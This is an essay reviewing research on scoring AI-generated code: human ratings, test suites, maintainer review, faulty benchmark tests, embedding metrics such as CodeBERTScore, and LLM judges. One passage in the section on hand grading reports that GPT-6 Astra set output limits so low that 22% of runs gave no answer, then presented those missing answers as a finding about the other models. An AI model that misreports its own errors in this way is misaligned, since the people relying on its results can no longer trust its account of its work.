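For *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (2023), Dibia, Fourney and colleagues recruited 49 professional programmers from a large technology company. The tasks came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, each with a hand-written solution and tests. Two versions of CodeGen and three of OpenAI's Codex, all early code models, wrote the programs.

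For each of 12 exercises, a programmer saw the description, the tests and two programs in random order. One was the reference solution and the other came from a model. The programmer first rated whether the two programs did the same thing. Since the reference is correct, this measured perceived correctness. The site then showed which program the model had written, and the programmer rated how useful it would be as a starting point and how much effort it would take to turn it into a correct solution. All three ratings used a five-point scale, and on the last one a 5 meant no effort.

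Dibia and colleagues excluded three people who answered unusually fast and did worse than chance on the first question. The other 46 rated 290 programs. Two people usually rated each program, and the researchers averaged their scores.

| Pair of measures | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| Usefulness and perceived effort to fix | 0.94 |
| Usefulness and perceived correctness | 0.87 |
| Passing the tests and perceived correctness | 0.66 |
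| Passing the tests and perceived effort to fix | 0.62 |
| Passing the tests and usefulness | 0.62 |

The 0.94 is less surprising given that a program makes a good starting point mainly if it needs little work, and that the same person answered both questions about the same program, one after the other. Dibia and colleagues conclude that saving effort may matter even more to programmers than accuracy. That conclusion depends on how they worded the question. Perceived correctness would probably have mattered more if they had asked whether people would use the program unchanged.

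The 0.66 correlation is the one that measures how well raters track correctness. It is higher than the 0.49 in Wen and colleagues' study, but these programmers had a correct solution to compare with, which raters usually lack. The scales also limit how high the correlation can go, because a program that differs from the reference only on one rare input might reasonably get a 4 for equivalence even though it fails the tests outright.

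### Useful code that fails its tests

Counting a score of 3 ("somewhat useful") or more as useful gives the following table.

| | Passed the tests | Failed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat useful | 75 | 90 |
| Less than somewhat useful | 2 | 123 |

Programmers rated 97% of the passing programs at least "somewhat useful", but they also gave 42% of the failing ones that rating or higher. More than half of the programs rated useful (90 of 165) were incorrect according to the tests, so the ratings are a poor measure of correctness.

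But the programmers were not wrong to call those 90 programs useful. One example in the paper is a counting function that fails its tests and needs only a call to `abs`, which removes a minus sign. Suppose the function would take ten minutes to write from scratch. A programmer who reads the model's version in two minutes and fixes it in one has saved seven minutes. A second programmer might give the function the same usefulness score because they think it already works, skip the fix, and end up with a function that fails on negative numbers. Only their answer to the question about equivalence would reveal the mistake.

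So the 42% is not a false approval rate. Dibia and colleagues do not report one, although they asked the question needed to calculate it.

The usefulness ratings also depended on help that programmers don't normally have, because the raters had already studied the reference solution and knew which program was the model's. Without a reference, programmers also have to spend effort finding the fault, and those who miss it may lose more time later than the code saved.

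The programmers only estimated the effort of fixing the code, because nobody asked them to fix it. Such estimates can be wrong even after people have done the work. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Experienced open-source developers were 19% slower when they used AI but thought it had sped them up. That result applies to the tools of early 2025, and METR (2026) considers its newer estimate a poor guide to the real effect. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and others found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while the AI ran.

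### Edit similarity and the combined metric

The tests give every failing program a zero, whether it needs one more word or a complete rewrite. Dibia and colleagues looked for a metric that could tell these apart, and tried edit similarity:

edit similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer program)

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character, and the formula uses the smallest number of edits that would turn the model's program into the reference. For example, if the model wrote `for d in str(n):` and the reference has `for d in str(abs(n)):`, the model's line needs five insertions to match. The longer line has 21 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 5/21, or 0.76. If this were the only difference from a 200-character reference function, the similarity would be 0.975.

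Edit similarity is a poor measure of correctness. Suppose the task is to add up the numbers from 1 to n, and the reference is `return n * (n + 1) // 2`. A model that writes a minus sign instead of the plus gets 0.96 and is wrong. A model that writes `return sum(range(n + 1))` is right, but its edit similarity is below 0.5. (Later metrics such as CodeBERTScore compare embeddings instead of characters.)

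Edit similarity was meant to measure effort, but even its correlation with perceived effort was weaker than that of passing the tests (0.48 against 0.62). One likely reason is that a wrong sign takes one keystroke to correct but can take much longer to find. Edit similarity also counts the changes needed to reach one particular solution, even when a programmer already has a different one that works.

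The combined metric uses edit similarity only where the tests give no credit:

combined = min(1, pass + edit similarity)

Here "pass" is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails, so a passing program scores 1 regardless of its similarity to the reference, and a failing one scores its edit similarity. The combined metric had a correlation of 0.70 with usefulness. The paper gives the correlation for tests alone as 0.62 in one place and 0.61 in another, so the 14% gain is relative, and the absolute gain is 0.08 or 0.09.

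Dibia and colleagues arrived at this formula after looking at how the ratings were distributed, and they do not report testing it on new programs. Their choice of exercises may also have made the formula look better. In a random sample, tests and edit similarity would have agreed for about 70% of the strongest model's programs, meaning that a program either passed and was more similar to the reference than the median, or failed and was less similar. The researchers wanted to study disagreements, so they took 20 exercises where that model's program passed with low similarity, 20 where it failed with high similarity, and 20 where the two measures agreed. This raised the share of disagreements from about 30% to two-thirds. Combining two measures helps more when they often disagree, so the gain would probably be smaller in a random sample.

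The 42% is probably also too high, because the sample contained extra failing programs that looked like the reference, and programmers tended to rate these as more useful than other failing programs.

The combined metric is a reasonable choice for predicting what programmers will find helpful. It would be a bad way to find errors, because the program with the wrong sign scores 0.96, almost as high as a correct one. Dibia and colleagues recommend looking at the two measures separately when diagnosing what a model gets wrong.

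### Code that passes its tests but fails review

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to merge into its code. They want a change to work, but they also care whether it comes with tests and documentation, and whether other people will be able to maintain it.

For its *Research Update* (2025), METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large projects, then ran tests that the original developers had written and the model had not seen. The model's code passed these tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff also reviewed 15 of the model's changes by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

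| Problem found in review | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

The 25% represents one change out of four, which is too few for reliable percentages. Still, the reviewers mostly objected to things that the tests didn't measure. METR estimated that the passing changes would need an average of 26 minutes of work before a maintainer could merge them, while the original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. On that rough estimate, the changes could have saved time even though no maintainer would have merged them as they were. Programmers in Dibia and colleagues' study similarly found some failing programs useful.

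In a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, the collection of Python bug reports that OpenAI audited. They reviewed 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their own projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. They may have rejected some of the others because they were looking at old versions of the code without the projects' usual automatic checks.

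METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 35 before it. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The 68% figure comes from 47 changes, so it is uncertain by about 13 points either way, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

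The gap also doesn't measure how often the tests were wrong. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the change didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality. Only the first two contradict the tests, because code can work and still be of poor quality, such as when it ignores the project's conventions. The reasons varied by model. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more passing changes rejected for not fixing the problem than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, and GPT-5 was weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

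Maintainers may also have differed in strictness. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so it is impossible to tell whether their gaps reflect strict reviewers or poor work by the models on those projects.

The maintainers knew that the changes had passed an automated check, and METR asked them to ignore missing tests. Both should have made them more lenient. But the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a change after review, so METR does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The newest model tested is also more than a year old, and later models may do better.

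### Tests that reject correct code

In the comparisons so far, code that failed a test was counted as wrong. In its February 2026 audit, however, OpenAI found that the tests were often at fault. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 hard problems, and OpenAI sorted most of the faults into two groups.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow. They enforced a detail of the original fix that the problem description didn't require, such as the function name that made valid fixes crash on import. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, because they checked for things that weren't in the description. One problem came from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three separate bugs in the same function. The benchmark's description covered only one of them, but the tests covered all three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for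 the other two.

Estimates of how common such faults are differ a lot. The audit's 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, not counting any faults among the problems OpenAI didn't audit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. In METR's study, maintainers reviewed some of the changes that had failed the tests and found a valid change for only one of 27 problems.

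METR's figure may understate the rate of faulty tests. The 27 problems were not a random sample, and METR counted a change as valid only if a maintainer would merge it. The maintainers rejected many changes that passed the tests, so they would presumably also reject some correct changes that had failed because of a bad test. OpenAI's figure is a better guide to how often tests reject working code, at least among hard problems.

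Faulty tests can make raters look less accurate than they are. Suppose 100 programs fail their tests, but ten of them are correct. Raters approve nine of these ten and 31 of the 90 incorrect programs. A researcher who trusts the tests will report a false approval rate of 40%, when the true rate is 31 out of 90, or 34%. Tests that cover too little can also pass an incomplete fix, and a rater who spots the problem will then appear to have rejected a correct program.

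A model can also pass an unfair test by reproducing an answer from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description. For one of them, a problem in the Django web framework, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the possibility that the parameter might have been added around Django 4.1. The model had apparently been trained on public material about that later version, so passing the test is weak evidence that it could have worked out the fix itself.

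### Grading to a maintainer's standard

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark meant to address both faulty tests and code that works but isn't good enough to merge. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, along with the criteria for grading them. A change scores zero if it fails any "blocker", a criterion that a maintainer would insist on before merging. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

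One task is to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that a program should use whenever it prints a warning. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to standard error. The output on screen is the same as if it had used the function for every line. But if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings would go to the file. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the change fails even though it behaves correctly today.

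That objection seems sensible, but another maintainer might have accepted the change. METR's reviewers rejected nearly a third of the human-written changes that their projects had previously merged, so maintainers may disagree about what should block a change. FrontierCode's maintainers also write the criteria in advance, and tests and LLM judges then apply them, so there is no new human judgement of each change.

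FrontierCode has some useful defences against bad tests. A language model can adapt the tests to the function names that a change uses, which should prevent failures like the import error in OpenAI's audit. Each task's author also checks whether the grading accepts a deliberately wrong solution and whether it rejects a valid one that differs from the reference. If the model being evaluated writes its own tests, FrontierCode runs them on the unfixed code, where they must fail, because a test that passes before the fix can't be detecting the bug.

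Lu and colleagues report an 81% reduction in grading errors, but it's not clear exactly what they measured. In one place they describe this as a lower rate of accepting wrong solutions than SWE-Bench Pro, and in another as fewer errors of both kinds than other leading benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a review of a later version, labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blockers per task and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the instructions describe a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the model should fix both. OpenAI calls a similar requirement a fault in the SymPy problem, where the tests also required fixes that the description didn't mention. The difference is supposed to be that in FrontierCode a careful programmer could infer the extra work from the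 instructions and the existing code. Reasonable reviewers might disagree about whether they could, and therefore about whether a test is thorough or unfair.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at release, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. Kimi K3's score fell much further, from 44.2% to 17.7%. The new tasks also require larger changes to larger projects, so stricter grading explains only part of the drop.

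Cognition's reviewers also found problems that maintainers had missed in code they merged. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution now differs from the change that the project originally accepted. Some of these differences may not be bug fixes, but the reviewers often found cases that the original code handled badly, and an AI agent found a security vulnerability in one merged change.

People can also grade the finished work by hand. In October 2026, Epoch AI did this for six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, which included coding and data analysis but also graphic design and planning research, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected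 or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

The models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models in a second round in November, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard for employees.

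Hand grading can find errors that a test of the code would miss. In one failure from the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. The experiment still produced results, and Astra reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities.

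## Embedding similarity as a score for generated code

Tests take time to write, and running a model's code safely takes setup. An easier way to score a program is to measure how closely it resembles a reference solution. Older metrics count shared words, and newer ones compare embeddings, in the hope that programs with the same meaning will have similar embeddings. Scores from CodeBERTScore, a widely used embedding metric for code, match programmers' ratings fairly well. They are much worse at separating programs that pass their tests from programs that fail, partly because a one-character bug leaves a program almost identical to the reference.

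### Counting shared words

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, looks at every run of one, two, three and four consecutive tokens in the output and counts how many also occur in the reference. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference for the cost of an order including tax is

`return price * count + price * count * tax`

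If a model writes a minus sign instead of the plus, its code is wrong but still matches nine of the ten single tokens, seven of the nine pairs, five of the eight triples and three of the seven runs of four, which gives a BLEU score of 0.66. A correct solution, `return price * count * (1 + tax)`, scores 0.43.

*Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) reports a case in which a model had to join the strings "a", "b" and "c". It generated `set(['a','b','b'])`, which joins nothing and miscopies the list, but scored 48 out of 100 on BLEU.

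To find out how well such metrics agree with people, they collected grades for answers to 472 questions from CoNaLa, a set of Stack Overflow questions with short Python solutions, usually one line long. Five models answered each question. The 16 graders, all researchers in software engineering, did not know where a snippet came from. They used this scale:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the problem |
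| 1 | Contains relevant information, but writing the solution from scratch is easier |
| 2 | Needs significant changes, but is still useful |
| 3 | Needs slight changes |
| 4 | Solves the problem |

Most of this scale measures how much work the snippet would save, like the usefulness and effort ratings that Dibia and colleagues collected. Only the top grade concerns correctness, and it records whether the graders thought the snippet was correct. Evtikhiev and Sokolov did not compare the grades with test results, so a metric's agreement with the grades shows only that it matches informed opinion.

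BLEU scores did not match the graders' scores very well. On a scale of 0 to 100, the graders gave OpenAI's Codex an average of 60 and the next-best model 40, while both models had a BLEU score of 33. Their scores on chrF, a metric that counts shared runs of characters, were 43 and 33. Evtikhiev and Sokolov then made dozens of artificial models by replacing some of a real model's answers with better or worse ones. For pairs of models, they checked whether each metric's scores led to the same conclusion as the graders' scores about which model was better, if either. The conclusions differed for 18% of the pairs with BLEU and 8% with chrF. They differed for 17% with CodeBLEU, even though it also compares the programs' structure.

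BLEU also did badly against a stricter human standard. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (Liguori, Improta and colleagues, 2022) compared 23 metrics with manual judgements of whether security-related code did what the instruction asked. The judges did not consider the reference. The versions of BLEU and a similar metric, ROUGE, that count runs of four tokens had the lowest correlations with these judgements. In assembly language, `jz` and `je` can do the same job, but a metric that matches tokens exactly counts them as different.

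### How CodeBERTScore compares two programs

In *CodeBERTScore*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2023) tried to solve this problem by comparing what tokens mean in context. Their metric uses CodeBERT, a model trained to predict hidden tokens in code, which they trained further on one programming language at a time.

1. Put the natural-language instruction in front of the reference, and put the same instruction in front of the generated program.
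2. Run the model on each of the two texts separately. It produces an embedding for every token, and each embedding also depends on the surrounding tokens.
3. Discard the embeddings of the instruction, which has now done its work as context. Also discard punctuation such as brackets and commas, but keep arithmetic operators.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between every remaining token in the generated program and every remaining token in the reference.
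5. Match each token to its most similar partner in the other program. Two tokens may share a partner.

Precision P is the average of these best similarities over the generated program's tokens, so it falls when the program contains material with no counterpart in the reference. Recall R is the same average over the reference's tokens, and falls when the program leaves something out. Two formulas combine them:

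F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

F1 weights precision and recall equally, while F3 weights recall much more heavily. The metric can also give rare tokens more weight than common ones.

Including the instruction helps slightly. It raised the metric's Kendall correlation with the CoNaLa grades from 0.50 to 0.52.

The method can recognise equivalent code that shares few tokens. For example, it matches parts of `math.sqrt(x)` with parts of `x ** 0.5`, although they share only `x`. Another example compares two programs meant to count how often one string occurs in another, including overlaps. The wrong program misses overlaps because it jumps ahead by the full length of each match, while the correct one moves ahead by one character. METEOR, another word-overlap metric, scores the wrong program higher, but CodeBERTScore scores the correct one higher. Zhou and colleagues picked these examples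 to illustrate CodeBERTScore's strengths, so the examples do not show how often it succeeds.

### A wrong program at 0.99

The order-total example shows how the method can fail. The similarities here are invented, and all tokens have equal weight. After masking, the reference has ten tokens. In the version with the minus sign, suppose that nine tokens match their counterparts perfectly and that the minus sign matches the plus with a similarity of 0.90. Precision and recall are then both

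(9 × 1.00 + 0.90) / 10 = 0.99

and so are F1 and F3.

The correct rewrite, `return price * count * (1 + tax)`, has eight tokens after masking. Some have a different role than in the reference, and the 1 has no obvious counterpart there. If the best similarities average 0.86 over the rewrite's tokens and 0.75 over the reference's, F1 is 0.80 and F3 is 0.76. The wrong program scores much higher than this correct one.

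A similarity of 0.90 between plus and minus is a reasonable guess, because the model learns by predicting hidden tokens and the two signs appear in much the same places. The nine unchanged tokens would score slightly below 1, since their embeddings also depend on the changed sign. The masking rule may make some bugs even harder to detect. Zhou and colleagues describe it as keeping only arithmetic operators, which suggests that it discards comparison signs. Changing `<` to `<=` would then affect the score only through the neighbouring tokens.

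Zhou and colleagues also found that even unrelated programs score high. Randomly paired, unrelated Java programs had an average similarity of 0.78, and C++ programs 0.76. They offer an optional rescaling, (score − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average for unrelated code. With Java's b, the wrong program's 0.99 becomes 0.95 and the correct rewrite's 0.80 becomes 0.09. Real rewrites this simple would probably score higher than my invented one, but rescaling cannot change which of two programs scores higher.

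### Agreement with ratings and with tests

Zhou and colleagues compared the metric with the CoNaLa grades. They also compared it with test results for programs that one version of Codex wrote in four languages to solve the short exercises in HumanEval, which Dibia and colleagues also used.

| Metric | Grades (Pearson) | Grades (Kendall) | Tests, Java (Kendall) | Tests, C++ | Tests, Python | Tests, JavaScript |
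|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.604 | 0.374 | 0.481 | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.248 |
| chrF | 0.635 | 0.470 | 0.532 | 0.319 | 0.394 | 0.302 |
| METEOR | 0.581 | 0.366 | 0.558 | 0.301 | 0.418 | 0.324 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.674 | 0.517 | 0.553 | 0.327 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

CodeBERTScore has the highest correlation with the grades, at 0.674. Its true agreement with programmers may be higher, because each snippet had only about 4.5 grades, and random error in the grades would tend to lower every metric's correlation. Evtikhiev and Sokolov considered that too few grades to compare metrics on single snippets, and used the grades only to compare whole models.

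On the tests, CodeBERTScore is not clearly better than METEOR. The two are within 0.03 of each other in every language, while the standard deviation of CodeBERTScore's results between runs was 0.05 to 0.09. METEOR doesn't use embeddings, so embeddings added little here.

The Kendall figures for tests are easier to interpret as shares of pairs. Zhou and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, and since a program either passes or fails, only pairs with one of each count towards the coefficient. A Kendall of 0.422 then means that the passing program scored higher in 71% of those pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The share is 78% for Java and 66% for C++ and JavaScript. The metric does contain information about correctness, but on these figures it would score the failing program higher in about a fifth to a third of pairs.

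The two sets of results come from different programs, so they cannot show how closely the grades tracked correctness. The range formula in the opening section implies that a similarity score with a 0.674 correlation with grades could have a wide range of correlations with correctness.

### Ten newer models

Naik (2024), in *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*, tested CodeBERTScore on programs written by ten models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and eight open models. Each model answered the 164 HumanEval exercises and 257 from MBPP, another set of short Python problems. The point-biserial correlation between CodeBERTScore and passing the tests was 0.162, which means passing programs scored about 0.04 higher on average than failing ones. The standard deviation of all the scores was 0.13.

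Edit similarity, the character-by-character measure from the previous section, did slightly better, at 0.186. It also had a Kendall correlation of 0.72 with CodeBERTScore, which means that the two measures ranked about 86% of pairs of programs in the same order.

The averages for some of the models on MBPP show how far the score can depart from correctness.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | F3 | Passed the tests |
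|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder | 0.802 | 0.709 | 0.752 | 0.717 | 1.2% |
| CodeLLaMA | 0.806 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.720 | 2.7% |
| CodeGemma | 0.718 | 0.785 | 0.749 | 0.778 | 49.4% |
| StarChat2 | 0.798 | 0.820 | 0.807 | 0.817 | 53.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.873 | 0.854 | 0.862 | 0.856 | 80.2% |

CodeLLaMA and CodeGemma have almost the same F1, although one passed 2.7% of the problems and the other 49.4%. CodeLLaMA's low recall is consistent with programs that have parts missing, and CodeGemma's low precision with programs that contain extra material, such as comments or examples. Their F1 scores may be close because F1 penalises both equally, even though missing code usually breaks a program and extra comments do not. F3, which gives recall more weight, puts CodeGemma clearly ahead.

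CodeLLaMA and WizardCoder did so badly that there may have been a problem with the format of their answers or the way the evaluation extracted the code. If so, the comparison is weaker evidence about those two models, but the metric still didn't reflect that almost none of their programs worked.

The metric ranked models better than it ranked programs. Across the ten models, average F1 correlated with pass rate at 0.83 on MBPP and 0.52 on HumanEval. On HumanEval, StarChat2 had by far the lowest F1, at 0.500, but passed 36.6% of the problems, while CodeLLaMA scored 0.705 and passed 1.8%.

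Naik also replaced the variable names in the generated programs with generic ones, which didn't change what the code did but lowered the average F1 from 0.879 to 0.847. That drop is nearly as large as the gap between passing and failing programs. The ranking of the programs hardly changed (the Spearman correlation between the scores before and after was 0.95), so renaming does little harm if it affects every program. It could matter more when one model uses the reference's names and another does not.

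Naik concludes that CodeBERTScore is unreliable for correctness but could measure editing effort. The second conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the 0.72 correlation is with edit similarity, which tracked perceived effort only modestly in Dibia and colleagues' study.

### Why the two studies disagree

Zhou and colleagues reported correlations of 0.319 to 0.553 with test results, and Naik reported 0.162. Part of the gap comes from the choice of coefficient. If scores followed a bell curve, a point-biserial correlation of 0.162 would mean that a passing program outscored a failing one in about 59% of pairs. On the same scale, Zhou and colleagues' results are 66% to 78%. The conversion is rough because the scores are far from a bell curve, with a long tail of very low values that can strongly affect a Pearson-type coefficient.

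The papers also seem to group programs differently. In their appendix, Zhou and colleagues restrict the Kendall comparisons to programs for the same problem. Naik does not describe the grouping, but the reported p-value is consistent with a single calculation over all 4,210 programs (421 problems times ten models). Pooling the problems could lower the correlation, because a failing program may resemble the reference when a problem has only one natural solution, while passing programs will score low when a problem has many.

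However, pooling is probably not the main reason. Zhou and colleagues also report Spearman correlations of 0.37 to 0.42, which their appendix defines over a whole collection of programs. The Python figure, 0.415, is the most comparable to Naik's 0.162 and is still more than twice as large.

The remaining differences are in the programs and the settings. Zhou and colleagues scored programs from one model, which would tend to share a style. The programs from Naik's ten models differed in how heavily they were commented, what names they used and whether they included extra code, which all affect a program's similarity to a reference but not whether it works. Zhou and colleagues also used F3 for correctness and chose a different layer to take the embeddings from for each language. They made these choices using HumanEval, though they used cross-validation to limit overfitting. Naik used F1 throughout,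 and the table above suggests that this lowered the metric's performance.

Neither paper reports rerunning one study's programs with the other's settings, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes. Naik's result is the better guide for comparing programs from several models, and Zhou and colleagues' is better for choosing between several attempts by one model. Someone relying on the score would still make many wrong choices, even at the higher figures.

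### Bugs of one edit

Both studies started with an embedding model from 2020. Current embedding models are much larger, but they also have trouble with small bugs. *ExecRetrieval* (Kapoor and Khan, 2026) contains 939 Python tasks, each with a correct program. All but one of the tasks also have four copies of that program, each with a single deliberate mistake, such as a wrong comparison or swapped arguments. Kapoor and Khan ran every program to confirm that the correct ones passed all their tests and the others failed at least one. They then used 23 embedding setups to search the whole collection for the program closest to each task's description.

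The best model, Google's Gemini Embedding 2, was very good at finding code on the right subject but only slightly better than chance at ranking working code above faulty copies. It always placed a correct program among its first ten results, but it placed one first for only 33.1% of the tasks, where picking at random from the correct program and its four faulty copies would give 20%. When the first result was wrong, it was one of the faulty copies 99.4% of the time. With only one faulty copy in the collection, the model ranked the correct program first 67.8% of the time, and with none, 99.3%.

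Across all 23 setups, a faulty copy scored at least as high as the correct program 44.3% of the time. The rate varied little by type of mistake, from 39.3% for a missing special-case check to 48.0% for a wrong comparison. Larger edits were no easier to detect than small ones, which suggests that the small size of an edit doesn't fully explain the difficulty.

The search compares a program with an English description, whereas CodeBERTScore compares it with a reference program. A direct test of reference-based scoring would score a faulty copy and a correct program written differently against the same third program. *Functional Consistency of LLM Code Embeddings* (2025) comes closer because it compares code with code, and it found that off-the-shelf embedding models were poor at recognising programs that do the same thing. According to Kapoor and Khan, the same work improved such models by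 training them on programs that look alike but behave differently, so the weakness may come partly from what the models learned rather than from using embeddings.

### Comments on code

Embeddings may suit text about code better than code itself, since rewording a comment usually doesn't change its meaning. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches*, studied four tools that write review comments on proposed code changes. Three of the researchers graded each of the tools' 5,164 comments from 1 (unrelated to the human reviewer's comment) to 5 (identical to it).

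One human reviewer had asked "Why waste time whitelisting it?", and a tool generated "Why do you want to whitelist it at the end?" The graders gave the tool's comment a 4, but its BLEU score was only 13 out of 100. Another reviewer had written "swallow?", meaning that the code silently ignored an error. A tool generated "stringbuilder?", which is irrelevant, but its BLEU score was 71 because one of its two tokens, the question mark, matched.

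The best embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, had a Spearman correlation of 0.38 with the grades, compared with 0.22 for BLEU and 0.12 for the original CodeBERT. ChatGPT, given both comments and the grading criteria, reached 0.47.

The 0.38 understates how well the metric did, because the graders gave 91% of the comments a 1 and a metric with a continuous scale cannot reproduce so many ties. Even if it ranked every comment in the right order, its Spearman correlation would be only about 0.50. ChatGPT gave whole-number grades, so it could match the ties and had no such limit. The comparison between 0.47 and 0.38 therefore favours ChatGPT.

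Embeddings still made many mistakes in practice. The researchers built a classifier that turned the similarity into a grade, and people had given a 4 to only 8% of the comments it graded 4.

None of these figures measures whether a review comment is right. Jiang, Liu and colleagues did not assess the code and assumed that the human reviewer was correct. A tool would get a 1 for finding a real bug the reviewer had missed and a 4 or 5 for repeating the reviewer's mistake.

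### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can read a program and reason about what it does without needing a reference. Researchers often check such judges against people first, which raises the same problem as with CodeBERTScore. In *DevBench*, Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) had nine models complete code in 1,800 realistic situations across six languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each completion for relevance and helpfulness on separate scales from 0 to 5. On 450 completions that three people had also scored, its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with the human average, which is high for this field.

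The table compares the judge's total scores with results on hidden tests for five of the models. The last column shows the average cosine similarity between Python completions and the reference.

| Model | Passed the tests | Judge's score (out of 10) | Similarity, Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% | 6.11 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3% | 7.71 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5% | 6.07 | 0.63 |
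| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.8% | 9.13 | 0.71 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 32.1% | 9.22 | 0.73 |

The judge gave its highest scores to the two models here that passed the fewest tests. Embedding similarity was also misleading on tasks that required completing complex syntax. DeepSeek's completions were closer to the reference than GPT-5.5's (0.71 against 0.67), but they passed 32.4% of the time, compared with 51.4% for GPT-5.5.

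Kumarappan and colleagues point out that they asked the judge about relevance and helpfulness, so a high score for a failing completion was not necessarily a mistake. The 0.81 shows that the judge can stand in for people's opinions of helpfulness, but it is not evidence that the judge can detect bugs.

Some of the gap may come from the benchmark. Language models wrote the tasks and their tests, and human reviewers checked whether each task was useful, realistic, suitably difficult and in the right category. Those criteria don't include whether the tests accept other valid solutions, so some correct completions may have failed. Mistral's average judge score of 9.22 is also hard to explain. Its C# completions had an average similarity of 0.00 to the references, which suggests that they were empty or unusable. C# makes up a sixth of the benchmark, so if the judge had given those completions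 zeros, Mistral's average could have been at most 8.33. Either the average leaves them out, or the judge gave high scores to completions that had nothing in common with the references.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, tested judges directly on correctness. They built 5,352 pairs of responses to competition programming problems, with one right and one wrong response in each pair. In most pairs, the responses were programs or repairs, and the right one passed every test while the other failed at least one. The rest were pairs of test cases, one with the wrong expected output. The judge had to pick the right response without running any code. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, so a judge that always chose the first response would score 50%.

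Kumarappan and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge from DevBench, scored 74.66%. So the same model can agree closely with people about helpfulness and still pick the wrong response in about a quarter of these pairs. The pairs are deliberately difficult, because strong models wrote both responses and their mistakes tend to be subtle. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost perfect on an older, easier benchmark.

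Models that reason at length before answering did much better than those that don't. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, beat much larger models trained specifically as judges. This suggests that judging code depends more on working through what a program does than on having learned what good answers look like. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably score higher.

Swapping the order of the two responses could also change a judge's accuracy substantially, and accuracy varied with which model had written the code. DevBench avoids the order problem by scoring one completion at a time, but Jiang, Chen and colleagues found that judges were less accurate when they scored responses separately than when they compared them. Judges also did better when they saw a response's comments and explanation along with the code. That may be because an explanation shows how the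 program is supposed to work, though a confident but wrong explanation could also influence the verdict.

Every pair contained exactly one correct response, so a judge never had to decide that both were wrong. The 74.66% therefore does not give a false approval rate, which a developer would need to know before letting a judge accept code without tests.

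## Embedding similarity and false statements in text

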